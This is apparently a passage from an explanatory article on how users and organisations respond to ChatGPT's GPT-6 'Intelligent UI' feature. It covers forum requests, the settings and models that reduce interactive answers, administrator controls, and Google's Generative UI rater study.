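Very little evidence shows what ordinary ChatGPT users think of Intelligent UI. Neither OpenAI nor an independent pollster appears to have published a survey about it or figures on how often people use the buttons and sliders it generates. People have no doubt discussed the feature on Reddit, Hacker News and X since October 2026, but nobody seems to have sorted or counted their comments. The most detailed statements from users are two posts on OpenAI's community forum, both from before the launch.

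### What two forum users wanted

*Feature request* came from a user who had ChatGPT make workout plans and thought it could already tailor them well to a person's goals, equipment and schedule. But after every set in the gym, the user had to type the weight, the number of repetitions, whether the set was complete and how much it hurt, which adds up to 72 entries in a session of six exercises with three sets each. The user wanted ChatGPT to generate a workout card with instructions, targets and editable fields, so that most entries would need only a tap or a small correction.

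Intelligent UI can make forms, but the user also wanted the card to be "stateful", so that it would keep track of what they had done. Pathak's coffee journal lost its entries after the session. Checklists may last longer. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 and Intelligent UI in ChatGPT* (2026), a guide for organisations, cites an OpenAI help article that says checklists can survive a refresh of the chat, though nothing carries over to another chat. Someone who trained three times a week would therefore have to keep returning to the same conversation, and a tick would still be much less informative than a record of the weight lifted.

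The other user's complaint was titled *ChatGPT has become too complicated, fragmented, and unpredictable*. This user wanted to hide unneeded features, have a simplified or "Classic-style" interface, and get more consistency between ChatGPT's different apps. The user also wanted ChatGPT to explain why an option was unavailable, rather than let people select it and then fail silently. The user asked for more control over how ChatGPT evolved, not for it to stop evolving.

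Intelligent UI could easily annoy someone like this even when each answer is good. ChatGPT chooses the format, so similar questions may get paragraphs one day and tabs the next. The feature also works in only some of the apps, and it isn't available at the highest thinking level. But the same person might be glad of a workout card, because someone can want a form for a repetitive job and plain text the rest of the time.

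A keyword search of the forum finds both posts, but it can't show how many people agree with them. OpenAI set up the forum mainly for developers, and people tend to write long posts when something is missing or has irritated them. Someone who found a generated calculator mildly useful has little reason to post about it. There is even less evidence on how users feel about copying text from an interactive answer or using one with a screen reader.

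There are small signs that some people wanted less of the feature. On 16 October, nine days after the launch, the Italian site Zon.it had a guide to removing the charts and buttons, which the news aggregator Zazoom summarised in *Come togliere grafici e pulsanti dalle risposte di ChatGPT con GPT-6* (2026) ("How to remove charts and buttons from ChatGPT's answers with GPT-6"). Zazoom also listed an article from 8 October whose headline ended "ma era necessario?" ("but was it necessary?"). A site may publish such a guide because readers are asking for it, or because it expects people to search for the phrase.

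### How to get fewer charts and buttons

Users cannot switch the visual elements off completely and keep GPT-6's ordinary thinking levels, but they have several ways to reduce or avoid them.

| What the user does | Where it is available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for plain text in the chat | Any conversation | Changes the style of that conversation only |
| Asks for plain text in custom instructions, which apply to every chat | Account settings | A standing request, which ChatGPT may not always follow |
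| Turns off "Layout and visuals" or chooses "Simple" | ChatGPT on the web | Fewer visual elements, though some may remain |
| Sets "Headers and lists" to "Less" | Web, iOS and Android | More paragraphs and less formatting; effect on Intelligent UI unclear |
| Selects GPT-5.6 Sol | Paid plans that include it | An older model without Intelligent UI |
| Selects the Pro thinking level | Pro, Business and Enterprise plans | GPT-6 Astra without Intelligent UI, under separate usage limits |

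OpenAI's help article explains how to turn off "Layout and visuals". Zazoom also listed a "Simple" option in mid-October, so accounts may have had different versions of the setting.

The "Headers and lists" control affects how ChatGPT formats text. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* gives the example of a request for job interview tips, which produces a checklist with a label for each item on "More" and a short paragraph with much the same advice on "Less". The paragraph suits someone who wants to paste the answer into an email, but OpenAI's description of the control doesn't mention charts or buttons, so choosing "Less" may not stop ChatGPT from including a calculator.

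Selecting an older model is the surest way to avoid interactive answers. OpenAI has kept GPT-5.6 Sol in the menu and says conversations set to it will stay on it. Users who choose it give up any improvement in GPT-6's answers and its ability to start replying while it is still thinking. Some interactive material may still appear, since ChatGPT had charts and quizzes before GPT-6. Free and Go users can't choose GPT-5.6 Sol, so they have to rely on settings and requests.

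Users can be surer of getting an interface than of avoiding one. OpenAI said at the launch that ChatGPT would build one whenever a user asked, Dellinger reported. But in its help article on the models, the company says only that text answers are "still possible".

### What administrators can switch off

An organisation that wants plain answers for all its staff has fewer options than a single user. In Enterprise and Edu, the plan for universities and schools, administrators can remove Intelligent UI by turning off access to GPT-6 Sol, but this also removes the newer model, GPT-6, from Instant through Extra High. Digital Matters looked for a separate switch for Intelligent UI in October and didn't find one. For the visual elements, OpenAI's Enterprise article refers readers to the web setting that each person can change.

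Access can also depend on a member's role, so two colleagues may get different kinds of answer. Administrators can check which models a member can use, and which settings determine this, under "Test" in the Models section of the admin console. The check doesn't change anyone's access.

Some Enterprise customers pay by the token, even for quick answers at the Instant level. If interfaces use more tokens, as Dellinger worried they would, these customers could get higher bills as well as reach their usage limits sooner. OpenAI's Enterprise article gives no figures for this.

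Digital Matters was more concerned about mistakes. It advised organisations to have staff check the arithmetic before a result goes into a budget or a board memo, because the tools look "finished and official". Staff would still need to do this after switching to a simpler style, since a written answer can contain the same wrong total. But the working would be easier to read if ChatGPT wrote it out.

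### What Google measured

OpenAI says it has evaluated the interfaces its models generate, but its release notes contain no scores. A single overall score would not be very informative. Pathak's Formula 1 panel was clear but incomplete, while the coffee tool looked good but had a timer that didn't work. An evaluation would need to rate clarity, usefulness and completeness separately, and have someone test the controls.

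Google has published more about its own system. Google Research's *Generative UI* (2025) describes software that creates a complete custom interface for any prompt, even a single word. Its examples include fashion advice, a lesson on fractals and a game for practising arithmetic. Google added the technique to its Gemini app as two experiments, dynamic view and visual layout. In dynamic view, Gemini designs and codes a new interactive page for each prompt.

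The researchers asked human raters to compare these pages with four alternatives: a website that experts had made for the same prompt, the top Google Search result, a language model's answer in plain text, and one with headings and lists. Raters liked the experts' websites best, followed closely by the generated pages. Both were well ahead of the rest.

The comparison with formatted text is the most relevant to ChatGPT, because its answers looked roughly like that before October. The result supports OpenAI's view that people often like an answer better when it has a designed layout. The comparison with the search result was less fair, since nobody had made that page for the rater's prompt.

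The raters' preferences did not reflect waiting time. Google Research acknowledged that a page could take a minute or more to generate and that the results were sometimes inaccurate. Google was also testing its own system, in which Gemini wrote each page's code from scratch. ChatGPT assembles ready-made components and can answer without any, so its answers may be quicker and less elaborate than the ones Google's raters saw. It is hard to guess how the raters would have scored ChatGPT's answers.

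### Why daily use could be different

Someone who asks ten questions a day and waits a minute for each page spends ten minutes waiting, which a rater who is shown finished pages doesn't experience. This objection is weaker against ChatGPT, which made Pathak's bill splitter in a couple of seconds and can display an interface while still writing it. Digital Matters notes that OpenAI has published two timing figures from its own tests. But displaying a calculator early doesn't end the wait, since it can't be used until its last field and formula are in place.

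The choice of prompts can change the result even more. Suppose that 80% of people prefer an interface when they are planning something, but only 20% prefer one when they want a quick fact. These figures are invented. If nine in ten test prompts are about planning, interfaces win 74% of the comparisons:

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%

If only two in ten of a person's everyday questions are about planning, the same tastes produce a very different figure:

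0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20% = 32%

People's preferences are the same in both calculations. ChatGPT could satisfy 80% of people in both situations by using interfaces for the plans and text for the facts. Its success therefore depends heavily on how well it chooses between them, and a study in which every prompt gets an interface can't measure that.

Raters also have less at stake than users. A rater judging someone else's mortgage calculator may notice that it is tidy and responds smoothly, but never check the formula. The borrower has a reason to compare the result with the bank's letter. Other faults appear only when people come back, as Pathak found with the journal. Novelty probably matters too, because answers with sliders become less interesting as people get used to them.

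OpenAI could learn something from how many people turn the visuals down, but a low number would not show that everyone else likes them, because many people never open the settings and some who dislike the buttons will just scroll past them. The company would learn more by giving a random half of willing users text answers for a month, using the same model for both groups, and then letting everyone choose. By then, most would know whether they missed the buttons.
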